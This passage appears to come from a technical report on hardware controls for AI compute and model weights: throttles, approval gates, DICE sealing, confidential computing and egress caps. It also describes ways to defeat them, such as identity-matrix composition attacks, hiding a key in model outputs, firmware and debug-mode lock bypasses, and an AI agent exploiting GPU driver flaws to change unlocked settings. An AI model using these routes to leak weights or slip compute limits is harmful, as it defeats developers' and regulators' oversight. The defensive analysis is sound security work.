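This selectivity is useful for restraining an AI agent on a shared machine, but it weakens a general compute cap. If other programs can still do most of their arithmetic, an adversary may be able to reorganise an AI workload to do the same. Ma and Forzani reply that the AI programs they tested already adapt well to limited memory, so there is little room to improve them. They tested only inference, so their results do not show how well the throttles would slow training.

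A less selective throttle may suit a smuggled chip better. In the same simulations, cutting the main memory's clock speed to one-eighth reduced prefill by 60% and decode by 68%. Cutting the clock of the network that connects the parts of the GPU reduced prefill by 87% and decode by 59%. Ma and Forzani set these options aside because they affect too many workloads, but that would be an advantage in a cap on all computation. Each cut on its own slows the chip far less than the offline-licensing scheme that Ansari describes, in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its performance.

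The throttles take effect quickly. The circuits change level in one cycle, and with the shared-memory and L2-reply throttles, the simulated prefill workload settled at its new speed within about 5,000 to 7,000 cycles. With the L2 cache shrunk, it took about 80,000 cycles because data already in the restricted part remained usable until new data replaced it elsewhere. At the A100's 1.41 GHz, that is about 57 microseconds, not the roughly 50 milliseconds the study reports.

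Ma and Forzani assume that the throttles have no interface visible to software. A real chip would still need a way to send commands to the throttles, and an engineer might well use a register. Locking the register at boot until the next reset could protect it but would also prevent later changes. A register that only allowed the speed limit to be lowered would let a detector on the chip slow the chip at any time, but the limit would have to start at a strict level, or restarting the chip would remove the throttle.

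### A working gate for approved jobs

The closest working system is *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), a prototype from November 2026 that approves individual jobs. It is built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture. Normally, the processor starts an accelerator by writing settings into its registers. In WADJET, the processor has no direct connection to those registers. It can only send each job to a gate, which checks that a separate authority has approved the job and then writes the settings.

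For the matrix-multiplication accelerator in the prototype, a job consists of 12 register writes. They give the locations of the input, weights and output, the sizes of the matrices, some control settings and the command to start. The authority encrypts the whole list and adds a sequence number and a tag that reveals any change. The gate decrypts the list into a holding area and checks the sequence number and tag. It records the sequence number as used before it sends the first write to the accelerator, so a job that fails halfway cannot run again under the same approval.

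Trusted boot software loads the secret key and sets a one-way lock bit in the gate. After that, no software can change the key until the gate resets. The gate does not start any job until the bit is set, so the accelerator would be unusable if the boot code failed to set it.

El-Hadedy tested the gate with a small language model that sent 210 jobs in each run. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. El-Hadedy also proved the main safety properties of the gate's circuit description for all possible inputs, assuming the separate cipher circuit works correctly. Starting a job took about 13 microseconds instead of 3, which added 0.5% to 1.4% to the running time of the test jobs. The same delay would be a larger share of the running time on a faster accelerator with shorter jobs.

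WADJET does not count or limit computation, but its authority has the information to do so. Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes about 2 × M × N × K operations, and the authority sets all three sizes. It could add up the operations in each job and stop issuing approvals when the total reached a cap. The chip would not need a meter, and resetting it would not erase the total because the authority would store it. However, the authority would have to stay in contact with the accelerator, and the size of every job would be revealed to it.

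An adversary who could reset the gate and load the old key could still run old jobs again, because a reset clears the key, the lock and the record of used approvals. El-Hadedy therefore requires a fresh key after every reset and assumes that untrusted software cannot reset or reconfigure the FPGA. On the prototype's chip, ordinary software can do both unless the processor's secure mode prevents it, and the prototype does not include that protection.

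## Restricting access to model weights

To run a model, an accelerator's arithmetic units have to read the weights unencrypted, and they reread many of them for every token the model generates. A flag that blocked all reads of the weights would therefore also stop the model from running.

Some phone apps store their models in encrypted form, but Moon, Kim and colleagues point out in *ASGARD* that this doesn't protect a model while it is running. An attacker who controls the operating system can wait for the app to decrypt the model and then copy it from memory.

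A lock can still restrict what happens around the reading:

| What the lock restricts | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The decryption key, once the weights have loaded | Later software decrypting the stored file | Copying the unencrypted weights from memory |
| The host's access to the accelerator's memory | The host reading the weights directly | Copying by software that the chip trusts |
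| The engines that can move data off the chip | A program on the accelerator sending unencrypted weights to the host | Sending them to whoever holds the transfer keys |
| The rate of outgoing data | Moving the whole model quickly | Slow leaks, and theft of small secrets such as keys |

### A secret that only the first code can read

The clearest published design for hiding a key is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines it for chips that have no access to a TPM. Each chip holds a random number, the unique device secret, that normally only DICE can read. After every reset, the chip does the following:

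1. DICE runs before any other measured code and computes a fingerprint of the code that will run next.
2. It combines the fingerprint with the device secret to make a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI).
3. It shuts off access to the device secret until the next reset and erases any traces from memory.
4. It starts the next code and passes it the CDI.

The standard gives this formula as one way to combine the two values:

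`CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))`

- `UDS` is the unique device secret.
- `FMC` is the first measured code, the firmware that runs immediately after DICE.
- `H` is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length.
- `HMAC(k, m)` is a keyed hash of the message m. Nobody can feasibly compute it without the key k, or work out k from the result.

A manufacturer may instead hash the device secret and the fingerprint together without a key, but the Trusted Computing Group notes that this gives about half as many bits of security.

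Shutting off access to the device secret is an until-reset lock that blocks reads instead of writes. If Q is a lock bit like the one that guarded LIMIT, the designer can put an AND gate on each wire that carries the secret out of its storage:

`value read = UDS AND Q`

Once Q is 0, every read returns zeros. Read-once memory would have a similar effect. The standard also allows a circuit that releases the secret only while the processor is executing DICE's instructions, or a separate security processor that has sole access to the secret. These two designs don't rely on early code to close a lock.

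An open debug port would let an engineer observe DICE as it runs. While the port is enabled, any read of the device secret, even by DICE itself, must therefore fail or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros.

#### Sealing a weight key to approved firmware

The standard doesn't specify what firmware should do with the CDI. One possible use is sealing, which means encrypting data so that only the same device in the same state can decrypt it.

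Suppose a developer has encrypted 1 terabyte of weights with a 256-bit key, W, and wants an accelerator to use them only while it runs firmware A. The chip boots A, which receives the CDI and derives a sealing key from it. The developer checks that the chip is running A and sends it W over an encrypted connection. A encrypts W with the sealing key and stores the result on the server's disk. After loading the weights, A erases W, the sealing key and the CDI from the chip.

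At the next start, A receives the same CDI, derives the same sealing key and recovers W. Now suppose an attacker changes one byte of A, perhaps to turn off an access check, and gets the chip to boot the altered version, B:

| | Firmware A | Firmware B, one byte different |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | H(A) | H(B), with about half its bits different |
| CDI | HMAC(UDS, H(A)) | HMAC(UDS, H(B)), which looks unrelated |
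| Sealing key | The key that encrypted W | A different key |
| Attempt to recover W | Succeeds | Fails |

With 256-bit values, the chance that both versions produce the same CDI is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The chip does not have to detect that B is hostile. B also cannot calculate A's sealing key, because DICE locked the device secret before B started.

An ordinary signature check would also reject B. Sealing adds protection when the attacker has stolen the signing key or loads an old version with a valid signature, since neither lets the attacker's software match A's fingerprint.

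The same firmware on another chip also could not recover W, because every chip has a different device secret. A developer with 10,000 accelerators would need a separately sealed copy of W for each. These copies would take up less than a megabyte in total, at under 100 bytes each, and all the chips could share the same encrypted weights.

The fingerprint describes A before it starts running, so if an attacker exploits a bug in A later, the CDI stays the same and the attacker may be able to steal it. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that firmware erase the CDI immediately after use, and that the manufacturer respond to a leak by updating the firmware, which changes the CDI. The update does not protect model weights if the attacker has already copied the encrypted weights and the sealed key, because the leaked CDI will always open that copy.

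DICE does not measure itself, so updating it normally leaves the CDI unchanged. If the manufacturer can update DICE, a developer who seals weights to A also has to trust whoever controls those updates.

#### Keeping the key through an update

A security patch changes the firmware's fingerprint just as an attack does, so a key sealed to the exact code becomes unavailable after every update. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a more detailed design based on the standard, therefore derives two secrets. One depends on the exact code and is suitable for proving what the chip is running. The other, for sealing, leaves the code out:

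`CDI_Seal = KDF(32, UDS, H(authority + mode + hidden), "CDI_Seal")`

KDF is a key derivation function, and 32 is the length of its output in bytes. "Authority" is a fingerprint of the public key or keys that the chip uses to verify firmware signatures. "Mode" records whether the chip started in normal, debugging or recovery mode, or had not yet been configured. "Hidden" is an optional extra value, such as a counter.

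Under this scheme, patched firmware can still recover W, but a chip in debug mode cannot. An old signed version with a known flaw can also recover W unless the chip has rollback protection. According to Pigweed, sealing works well only alongside a system that verifies firmware at boot. A manufacturer could also change the sealing key by advancing the counter in the hidden value, after resealing W under the new key.

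Sealing to the exact code looks better for a leading model in a well-connected data centre, because the developer can resend W after each update. The stable version suits chips that must restart without a connection.

Firmware is only the first of the programs that handle the weights. Pigweed lets each program repeat the calculation for the next one, using its own CDI in place of the device secret. Each program must destroy or lock its CDI so that the next one can't use it. A key derived at the last stage then depends on every stage before it. If the developer sealed W at the first stage instead, a changed program at a later stage could still request the weights from the approved firmware.

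Sealing does not tie W to an owner or a place. A thief who took the whole server, including its disk, could start the approved firmware and let it recover W. The thief might be unable to read the weights but could run the model. To prevent this, the chip would have to request W from the developer at every start, so the developer could refuse.

### Confidential computing on current accelerators

NVIDIA's confidential computing works more like this second approach. It uses attestation (a signed report of a chip's identity, firmware and settings), encrypts transfers and blocks host access.

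The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU protects from the host. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, an attestation service checks reports from both the CPU and the GPU before the virtual machine receives secrets such as a model's decryption key. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the model stays encrypted until a program called a key broker releases the key after this check.

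The GPU cannot directly access the virtual machine's protected memory, so the virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared buffer. The GPU copies them and decrypts them inside its own protected memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that each message uses a new counter value, so a host that records a message and sends it again will cause an error. Every message also carries a tag that reveals any change to it.

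Gu and colleagues describe how the H100 restricts data leaving the protected part of its memory. The chip blocks the host from accessing this memory. Once a compute engine has used protected memory, it can no longer reach unprotected memory, and any attempt triggers a fault. A program running on the GPU therefore cannot write the weights directly to the host. It must use a copy engine, a circuit that moves data and encrypts whatever leaves protected memory.

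This is the closest any shipped accelerator comes to the restriction on engines in the table above. However, the virtual machine holds the keys to the copy engines' output, so anyone who controls the virtual machine can decrypt that output. This is reasonable when a customer runs its own model on a cloud it doesn't trust, but it is not enough to protect a developer's weights from a customer the developer doesn't trust.

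#### Protecting the model from the customer

A developer in that position must ensure that the virtual machine runs only approved software. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one attempt, the Weight Custody Manifest, from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. The developer signs a list of conditions. When the customer's server requests the weight key, a broker sends it a single-use challenge, and the server's reports must include that challenge and a measurement of the running program. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key so that only that program can decrypt it.

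The developer can withdraw access later but cannot recall weights that someone has already copied. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite, however, uses synthetic certificates and skips the GPU's cryptographic check, so passing all 91 tests shows only that the software's logic works.

NVIDIA also offers Confidential Bare-Metal, a version without a virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says AI developers can use it to run and verify a dedicated server themselves while excluding the company that owns the infrastructure.

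None of these products is documented as hiding the weight key behind a DICE-style lock in the accelerator. The H100 uses a similar method for a different key. Gu and colleagues report that it combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. The weight key instead goes to the virtual machine, so a flaw in the CPU's protection could expose the weights before they reach the GPU.

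*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for AI developers who expect attacks from the most capable states. Under the standard, weights would arrive encrypted, only the accelerator would decrypt them, and the accelerator would control which memory the host can access. According to the draft, memory isolation and code verification on Blackwell still depend on the CPU.

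One of NVIDIA's gates is a "ready" setting in the driver that records whether the system has passed attestation. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, setting it to 0 after attestation stops the driver from loading, and only a reset of the whole virtual machine will fix this. Because the driver sets this value, it offers no protection from an adversary who controls the driver, even though it resembles a hardware lock that lasts until reset.

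#### More than one GPU

Large models need many GPUs, and weights or results may pass between them. The protection has expanded with each generation:

| Generation | Largest group described | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside a single protected domain |

The host still has some control over these groups. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), in a server with eight B300 GPUs, a Blackwell model, the host runs the software that manages the switches between the GPUs. The virtual machine can check only the parts of the network's state that are visible to it.

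Speed no longer seems to be a major obstacle. NVIDIA reports that protected Blackwell GPUs run models at up to 98% of their normal speed.

### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

An egress cap limits how much data can leave a chip, server or building. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes have left a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used. Unlike most defences, the cap works even if nobody notices the theft.

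One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. The time it takes to leave is its size divided by the rate:

`(8 × 10^12 bits) / (10^11 bits per second) = 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s`

`1,000 GB / (1 GB per day) = 1,000 days at 1 GB a day`

The slower rate is about 11.6 kilobytes per second, roughly a millionth of the faster one.

A thief can steal the weights faster by compressing them first, a method that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines. If a copy one-eighth the size were still useful, the thief could extract it in 125 days. The developer should base the cap on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

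#### Where to put the cap

Thiergart and colleagues describe a "weight enclave", an isolated network in a single building that contains every system with direct access to the weights. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. Capping every link between accelerators would make a large model unusable, because the accelerators have to exchange results constantly. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights fills at least 13 of them. The draft does not specify a rate for the boundary, because the right limit depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

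An until-reset lock could protect such a limit in the same way as LIMIT, if the boundary device's boot code set the lock before any data could leave. A rate limit also avoids the refill problem, because the device keeps no daily total that a reset could erase. But at 11.6 kilobytes per second, a 1-megabyte document would take about 86 seconds to leave. To allow short bursts, the device would need to keep a count that survives resets.

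The cap also has to apply to the combined output of all copies of the model. If 100 enclaves held the same weights and each could send 1 gigabyte a day, an attacker who had compromised all of them could take a different piece from each and have a whole 1-terabyte model in ten days.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already uses egress limits. The paper also recommends allowing messages to leave only in reply to incoming requests, so that a compromised server cannot start sending data on its own.

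#### What else the cap would block

A cap on outgoing data limits a model's answers as well as the theft of its weights. If a token takes up about 4 bytes, a cap of 1 gigabyte a day allows 250 million tokens, or about 2,900 per second. That would serve only 58 people at once at 50 tokens per second each.

A service with a million simultaneous users at that speed would send 200 megabytes per second, or about 17 terabytes a day. A cap loose enough to allow this would also let a terabyte of weights leave in 83 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that other controls are needed if it isn't. Egress caps therefore suit a model used for internal research much better than a popular public one.

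Compressing the answers would help, because text usually compresses better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests splitting the work between two models. The stronger one would only answer questions, within a strict bit limit, and a weaker one outside the cap would use those answers to write the full text.

The cap would also slow backups, generated video, transfers of the model to another site, and detailed records for researchers who study the model's internal workings. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving large files on encrypted physical media, keeping data-heavy work inside the enclave, and removing a model's hidden reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. They concede that training one model across several sites might become infeasible.

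#### Small secrets still get through

The weight key W is only 32 bytes long, so even at 11.6 kilobytes per second it could leave the enclave in about 3 milliseconds. An attacker who had already copied the encrypted weights from a backup could then decrypt them despite the cap on outgoing data. The lock on the key and the cap therefore depend on each other.

Checking the model's answers for hidden data makes such a leak harder. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a method that raises an alarm when responses differ too often from what an honest server would produce. Some attacks that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking W would take about 8,500 tokens, or 34 per response over 250 responses. The method is much better at slowing the theft of a whole model, which would take about 270 trillion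 tokens at that rate.

### Ways around a weight lock

#### Approved software

Software that is allowed to use the weights may also be able to leak them. Running a model consists largely of multiplying inputs by weight matrices. If the input is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the result is the weight matrix itself. An attacker who could choose the input to a single approved multiplication, and send the result out through an approved copy operation, could extract the weights without running any forbidden code.

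Thiergart and colleagues call this kind of combination a composition attack and say that current accelerators cannot prevent it. They consider two remedies promising. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in the research design Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the developer could combine many steps into one larger program and verify that neither it nor any permitted sequence of such programs leaks the weights. The second method doesn't require the chipmaker's help but makes the software harder to write.

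Exploiting a bug in an approved program is a simpler way to obtain the weights. NVIDIA states that its confidential container design does not protect against flaws in the application, so a web server that can be tricked into returning the wrong file could still leak the weights, even if attestation shows that it is the approved version.

#### Weights left in memory

Besides wiping memory at each reset, the H100 has to wipe memory that a program releases while the chip is running. Gu and colleagues found that the commands for this are signed, so the host cannot alter them, but the signal that the wipe has finished is unprotected. A host that forged this signal might cause the driver to treat memory as clean before the wipe has finished.

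On other accelerators, the software around the chip may have to clear leftover data. Moon and colleagues extended a protected environment on a phone-type chip to include its AI accelerator. Their design relies on a small trusted program to wipe memory before the ordinary operating system regains access to it, and on a reset that clears all data stored in the accelerator.

#### Copies on other machines

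A lock controls only the weights on its own chip. The developer may have other copies on the training cluster, in backups, on researchers' machines and with business partners. An attacker will look for the least protected copy, and one who finds an unencrypted copy doesn't need to break any locks. The broker is another target, since it can release the keys for every server at once.

To make the locks worthwhile, the developer would have to encrypt the model as soon as training produced it and keep every unencrypted copy inside protected hardware. Older accelerators that lack the necessary features could not hold the model.

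#### Imitating the model

An attacker can also learn about a model from the answers its developer deliberately sends out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites research in which attackers used a model's public interface to recover approximate weights or details of its design. It also warns of distillation, in which an attacker trains another model to imitate the original's answers, though the original's refusals might keep the imitation from learning some dangerous abilities.

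A cap of 1 gigabyte a day would still let out 25 billion tokens of text in 100 days. Hardware cannot distinguish text that will be read from text that will be used to train a model. The developer can limit how much each customer receives and look for suspicious patterns, but both depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same customer.

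## Testing the limit against software

A lock can work perfectly and still fail to enforce a limit, because software may have another way to reach whatever the lock protects. A reviewer can look for these other ways by making three lists:

1. Every path to the guarded resource, including other addresses, other circuits that can read or write it, and every setting that changes the limit's effect.
2. Everything that can write to the lock, including firmware, debug ports and reset signals.
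3. All the code that runs between a reset and the moment the lock closes.

For the LIMIT register that holds an accelerator at 40% of its speed, the first list would include LIMIT itself and the throttle's on/off switch. The second would include the driver, the debug port and every reset signal that reaches the lock bit. The third would include the boot ROM and any firmware it loads before the lock closes.

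MITRE's catalogue of design weaknesses covers many of the mistakes that these lists can reveal. A debug mode that overrides locks is one of the 11 entries in the main part of MITRE's *Weaknesses in the 2025 CWE Most Important Hardware Weaknesses List*. Experts also gave high scores to lock bits that software can rewrite and to sensitive settings left outside a lock, but MITRE put these two in a supplement because it had too little data on them.

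### Every path to the resource

MITRE's *CWE-1233* describes a lock that protects some important settings and leaves others open. Its example is a sensor that shuts down an overheating chip. Firmware sets the critical temperature (125°C by default), a calibration value that converts the sensor's reading into degrees, and a switch that turns automatic shutdown on. In the flawed design, the lock covers only the critical temperature. Software cannot raise that temperature, but it can change the calibration so that the chip never appears to reach it, or turn the shutdown off.

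A compute cap could fail in the same way. Suppose a meter adds 1 to its count for every million operations, and a separate register sets that number of operations. If the lock protects the maximum count but not this register, software could change the million to a billion and run 1,000 times as many operations under the same cap.

MITRE's fix puts all three settings behind one lock, but the shutdown switch is still off by default. If the boot code closes the lock without first turning the switch on, the chip has no overheating protection until the next reset. A reviewer therefore has to check both which registers the lock covers and which values the boot code locks.

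A protection that reacts to a forbidden change can also be too slow. MITRE cites a chipset in which software could briefly enable writing to the BIOS, the computer's start-up firmware. A routine was supposed to detect this and disable writing again, but an attacker could write to the BIOS before it did. The gate on LIMIT's write signal avoids this problem because it blocks the write itself.

#### Overlapping addresses

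A single register can respond to several addresses, as in the OpenTitan module described earlier. A related problem, which MITRE lists as CWE-1260, occurs when two protected memory ranges overlap. Suppose one rule makes addresses 0 to 99 read-only, and another lets the driver write to addresses 80 to 149. The chip can apply only one of these rules to addresses 80 to 99. If it applies the looser one, the driver can change the data at 20 addresses that the designer meant to protect. Applying the stricter rule or rejecting overlapping ranges would be safer.

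#### A second engine

Modern chips contain many circuits that can read and write memory without involving the main processor. A circuit with legitimate access to protected data may be able to pass that data to one without access. Security engineers call the first circuit a "confused deputy" because it ends up using its access on behalf of the second.

Restuccia, Meza and colleagues, in *A Framework for Design, Verification, and Management of SoC Access Control Systems*, give a method for finding these leaks from a list of access rights. For any two engines, A and B, it calculates two sets:

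`channels = (what A can write) ∩ (what B can read)`

`exposed = (what A can read) − (what B can read)`

The symbol ∩ means "in both lists". If neither set is empty, A could copy exposed data into a channel, where B could read it.

Suppose a copy engine can read the model weights and write to a shared buffer, while the host can read only the buffer. The weights are then exposed to the host through the buffer. The designer could remove one of the engine's permissions or, as on the H100, make the engine encrypt whatever it copies out.

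The method compares engines two at a time, so it reports a longer route only as separate steps. If engine A can pass weights to engine B through one buffer, and B can pass data to the host through another, the tool warns that B can obtain the weights and that the host can obtain the contents of the first buffer. It does not warn that the host can obtain the weights. A designer who trusted B and thought the first buffer unimportant might dismiss both warnings.

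Data can also leak when access rights change, even if each set of rights looks safe by itself. One engine might copy secrets into shared memory in one operating mode, and another engine might read that memory in the next. Restuccia and colleagues found this problem in their own test design, and their tool generated firmware that wipes the shared memory before the rights change. An accelerator that gave the host access to memory after a model finished running would need the same precaution.

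### Everything that can write the lock

MITRE's *CWE-1231* covers lock bits that can change after software has set them. This could happen if a designer built the lock as an ordinary register, so that it stored whatever software wrote. With LIMIT at 40 and the lock closed, a correct lock and a faulty one would respond as follows:

| What the driver does | Correct lock | Faulty lock |
|---|---|---|
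| Writes 100 to LIMIT | LIMIT stays at 40 | LIMIT stays at 40 |
| Writes 1 to the lock bit | Lock stays closed | Lock opens |
| Writes 100 to LIMIT again | LIMIT stays at 40 | LIMIT becomes 100 |

A test that stopped after the first row would pass both designs. MITRE therefore tells testers to attack the lock directly and indirectly, and to include a power cycle.

Debug modes are one indirect route. In the example from MITRE's *CWE-1234*, the lock bit works correctly but the circuit also allows writes in two special modes. In the notation used for LIMIT, where Q is 0 when the lock is closed, the faulty gate is:

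`write signal = write request AND (Q OR scan mode OR debug mode)`

Scan mode is a factory test mode in which engineers can load values directly into a chip's storage cells. If software can turn on either mode, the value of Q no longer matters. MITRE recommends removing the exceptions or letting only authorised people turn on the modes. For a compute cap, those people should not include the chip's owner.

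Both entries also use code from the Hack@DAC'21 contest chip, in which a reset signal and a debug signal could each open the locks. The correction in CWE-1231 removes only the reset signal, and the correction in CWE-1234 removes only the debug signal, so a designer who copied either one would leave the other flaw in place.

### What verification tools can find

Engineers usually test a design by simulating it with chosen inputs, but they cannot try every possible input. A single write with a 32-bit address and a 32-bit value has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible forms. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

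Formal verification instead proves that a property holds for every input. For a lock bit, the property might be that a closed lock stays closed until reset. The lock bit's truth table proves this for one clock cycle, because every row that starts at 0 also ends at 0. The same argument applies to every later cycle, so no sequence of writes can reopen the lock. Programs called model checkers can reason this way about much larger circuits, although they may run out of time or memory. El-Hadedy's proof that WADJET's gate releases only approved jobs shows that formal verification can work on a real accelerator gate.

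A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Proving that LIMIT's lock stays closed would not reveal an unlocked calibration register. The proof also applies only to the circuit description, so it would not catch a protection that layout tools later removed or a fault an attacker caused by disturbing the voltage.

#### Checking who can reach what

Restuccia and colleagues combined access control with security testing in a framework called AKER. It puts a small circuit, called a wrapper, around each engine that can access memory. The wrapper blocks every request until a root of trust, in this case OpenTitan, gives it a list of permitted addresses. If the engine requests an address that isn't on the list, the wrapper disconnects the engine until the root of trust allows it to reconnect.

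Checking requests at the engine also avoids an identification problem. On a commercial chip that Restuccia and colleagues tested, a protection unit near the memory received requests from three engines under the same identification number. It could not tell the engines apart, so it could not give each one its own private memory. The wrappers made private memory for each engine possible and added only one clock cycle to each request.

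In AKER's testing method, the reviewer decides whom to distrust, lists what needs protection, picks the relevant weaknesses from MITRE's catalogue, writes security requirements, converts them into precise properties and tests those. One requirement is that an engine cannot exchange data with memory while its wrapper is resetting. To test it, the tool tags data from the engine and reports a failure if any tagged data reaches memory. This can reveal an indirect route that a test of individual registers would miss. Restuccia and colleagues turned about two dozen general templates into roughly 1,800 specific checks.

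These checks run in simulation, so they can find a leak only if the test program creates the conditions for it. They also rely on the root of trust and the chip's internal connections working correctly. AKER cannot check whether the designer chose the right policy. If the policy let the driver write to the meter's settings, AKER would allow those writes.

For a compute cap, the best approach is probably to formally verify the lock and its gate, because they are small, and to run information-flow tests on the many circuits around them. Both methods still require trusting the code that sets the lock.

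### Code that runs before the lock closes

Firmware is usually the largest part of the design that a reviewer still has to trust. A lock may need only a few logic gates, but firmware can be long and complicated, and the manufacturer changes it with every update. If the chip fails to check firmware signatures correctly, an adversary who controls the host may be able to run their own code on the chip's internal processors.

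#### EntrySign

AMD's processors had such a failure, which Google researchers named EntrySign. It affected microcode, the updatable code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. A manufacturer normally signs a short fingerprint of an update instead of the whole file, which is safe only if nobody can make a different update with the same fingerprint.

Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, quotes Google's explanation of the flaw. AMD calculated the fingerprint with a function designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who has the key can produce two inputs that give the same result. Every chip needed the key to check updates, and AMD had used the same key across several generations, so someone who learned it from one chip could attack the others. Google's researchers created updates that AMD's processors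 accepted even though AMD had never approved them.

Google reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, and AMD sent a fix to its customers on December 17. The companies announced the flaw on February 3, 2025, and Google published the details a month later. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 for severity and said an attacker would need administrator rights to exploit it. Those rights would be hard for an outsider to get, but the owner of a smuggled accelerator would already have them.

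The flaw could expose the data of cloud customers who relied on AMD's confidential computing. *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), an advisory from the server maker MiTAC, states that AMD had received no reports of actual attacks.

AMD replaced the weak function with a secure one. A separate security processor on the chip now installs the new check before the main processor cores can load any microcode. But according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the full fix requires a new BIOS from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. Fourteen months after the announcement, Ubuntu was still preparing updates that would work safely on machines with the old BIOS.

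A cloud customer can ask for an attestation report and refuse to use a server that lacks the fix. This works because the customer wants the protection. Someone trying to escape a compute cap would prefer to keep the flaw and might never install the new BIOS. The issuer of compute licences could refuse to renew them for unpatched chips, but this would not help if hostile firmware could ignore the licence check.

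Such firmware still could not change LIMIT if boot ROM had already locked it, which is another reason to lock it before the chip accepts any code from the host.

#### Flaws in current accelerators

Debug-override weaknesses also occur in current AI hardware. cve.yack.one's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks*, a page that collects vulnerability reports, lists one from March 2026 in a microcontroller for NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU. An attacker could change registers that the product does not support changing, and so tamper with data or put the device out of service. The flaw has a medium severity score of 5.9, and its description does not mention any performance limit or model weights.

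GPU drivers add another risk. NVIDIA regularly publishes fixes for security flaws in its drivers, and some of these flaws let an ordinary program gain extra privileges. An AI agent with a normal user account could use such a flaw to reset the GPU or change any setting that the designer left unlocked, but not to open a sound hardware lock.

### Limits on chips already sold

For years, chipmakers have sold products with deliberate limits that users wanted to remove. The history of those limits helps show how a compute cap might fail.

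#### NVIDIA's mining limiter

In February 2021, NVIDIA released the RTX 3060, a $329 gaming card that slowed itself down when it detected Ethereum mining. NVIDIA wanted to discourage cryptocurrency miners from buying cards meant for gamers. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* quoted NVIDIA's earlier assurance that the limit was "not just a driver thing". The limit relied on a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

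NVIDIA itself undid the limit the following month with a beta driver, version 470.05, which it gave to developers and Windows testers. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that the driver lacked the complete throttling code. The card mined at about 25 million hashes (mining calculations) per second with the limit and, according to Notebookcheck, at 45 to 50 million with the beta driver.

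An NVIDIA spokesman told TechRadar that the driver had accidentally included code for internal development (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people could still download copies elsewhere.

The driver came from NVIDIA, so nobody had to forge a signature or attack the chip, and checking the driver's origin would not have revealed the problem. Chipmakers need unlocked software for their own testing, so the same accident could happen with a compute cap. They could guard against it by making development software run only on chips whose fuses mark them as development chips.

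NVIDIA extended the limiter to several other cards in May 2021. By August, a mining program called NBMiner could reach about 70% of full speed on limited cards. On May 7, 2022, a little over 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the mining-power marketplace NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of these cards.

The 2021 failure was in the driver. It is less clear which layer failed in 2022, because NiceHash did not publish its method. Its software may have disguised the mining so that the card did not recognise it, or interfered with the driver or firmware that applied the limit. In either case, miners did not have to alter the chip.

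Slowing mining without affecting games was harder than capping all computation, because the limiter had to distinguish mining from other work. A cap that applied only to AI training would have the same problem.

#### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand is closer to a compute licence. Some Xeon server processors contain extra circuits, such as those that speed up compression and encryption, that stay off until the customer pays for them. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the operating system passes a signed activation file to the processor, which checks it in hardware against a certificate it already holds. The function becomes fully available after a cold reboot.

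The host can withhold the message but cannot forge one, as with Petrie's security blocks. A compute cap could use the same kind of check, but it would also need an allowance that decreases as the chip works.

No bypass of Intel On Demand is publicly known. This is weak evidence that it could resist a determined attacker, because its customers are mostly businesses that want support from Intel, and the functions it unlocks are worth much less than an unrestricted AI accelerator.

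#### Disabled parts

Manufacturers also sell chips with some of their processing units turned off, either because the units are defective or to create a cheaper product. The strength of this limit depends on how they turn the units off. AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card, released in December 2010, had 1,408 active processing units out of 1,536. The limit was partly a firmware setting, and owners soon discovered that installing the firmware of a more expensive model, the HD 6970, turned on the remaining units in many cards.

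Fuses can make the same kind of limit much harder to remove. The main server version of NVIDIA's H100 has 132 of its 144 processor cores enabled, and there is no publicly known way to restore the other 12 with software.

| Limit | What enforced it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
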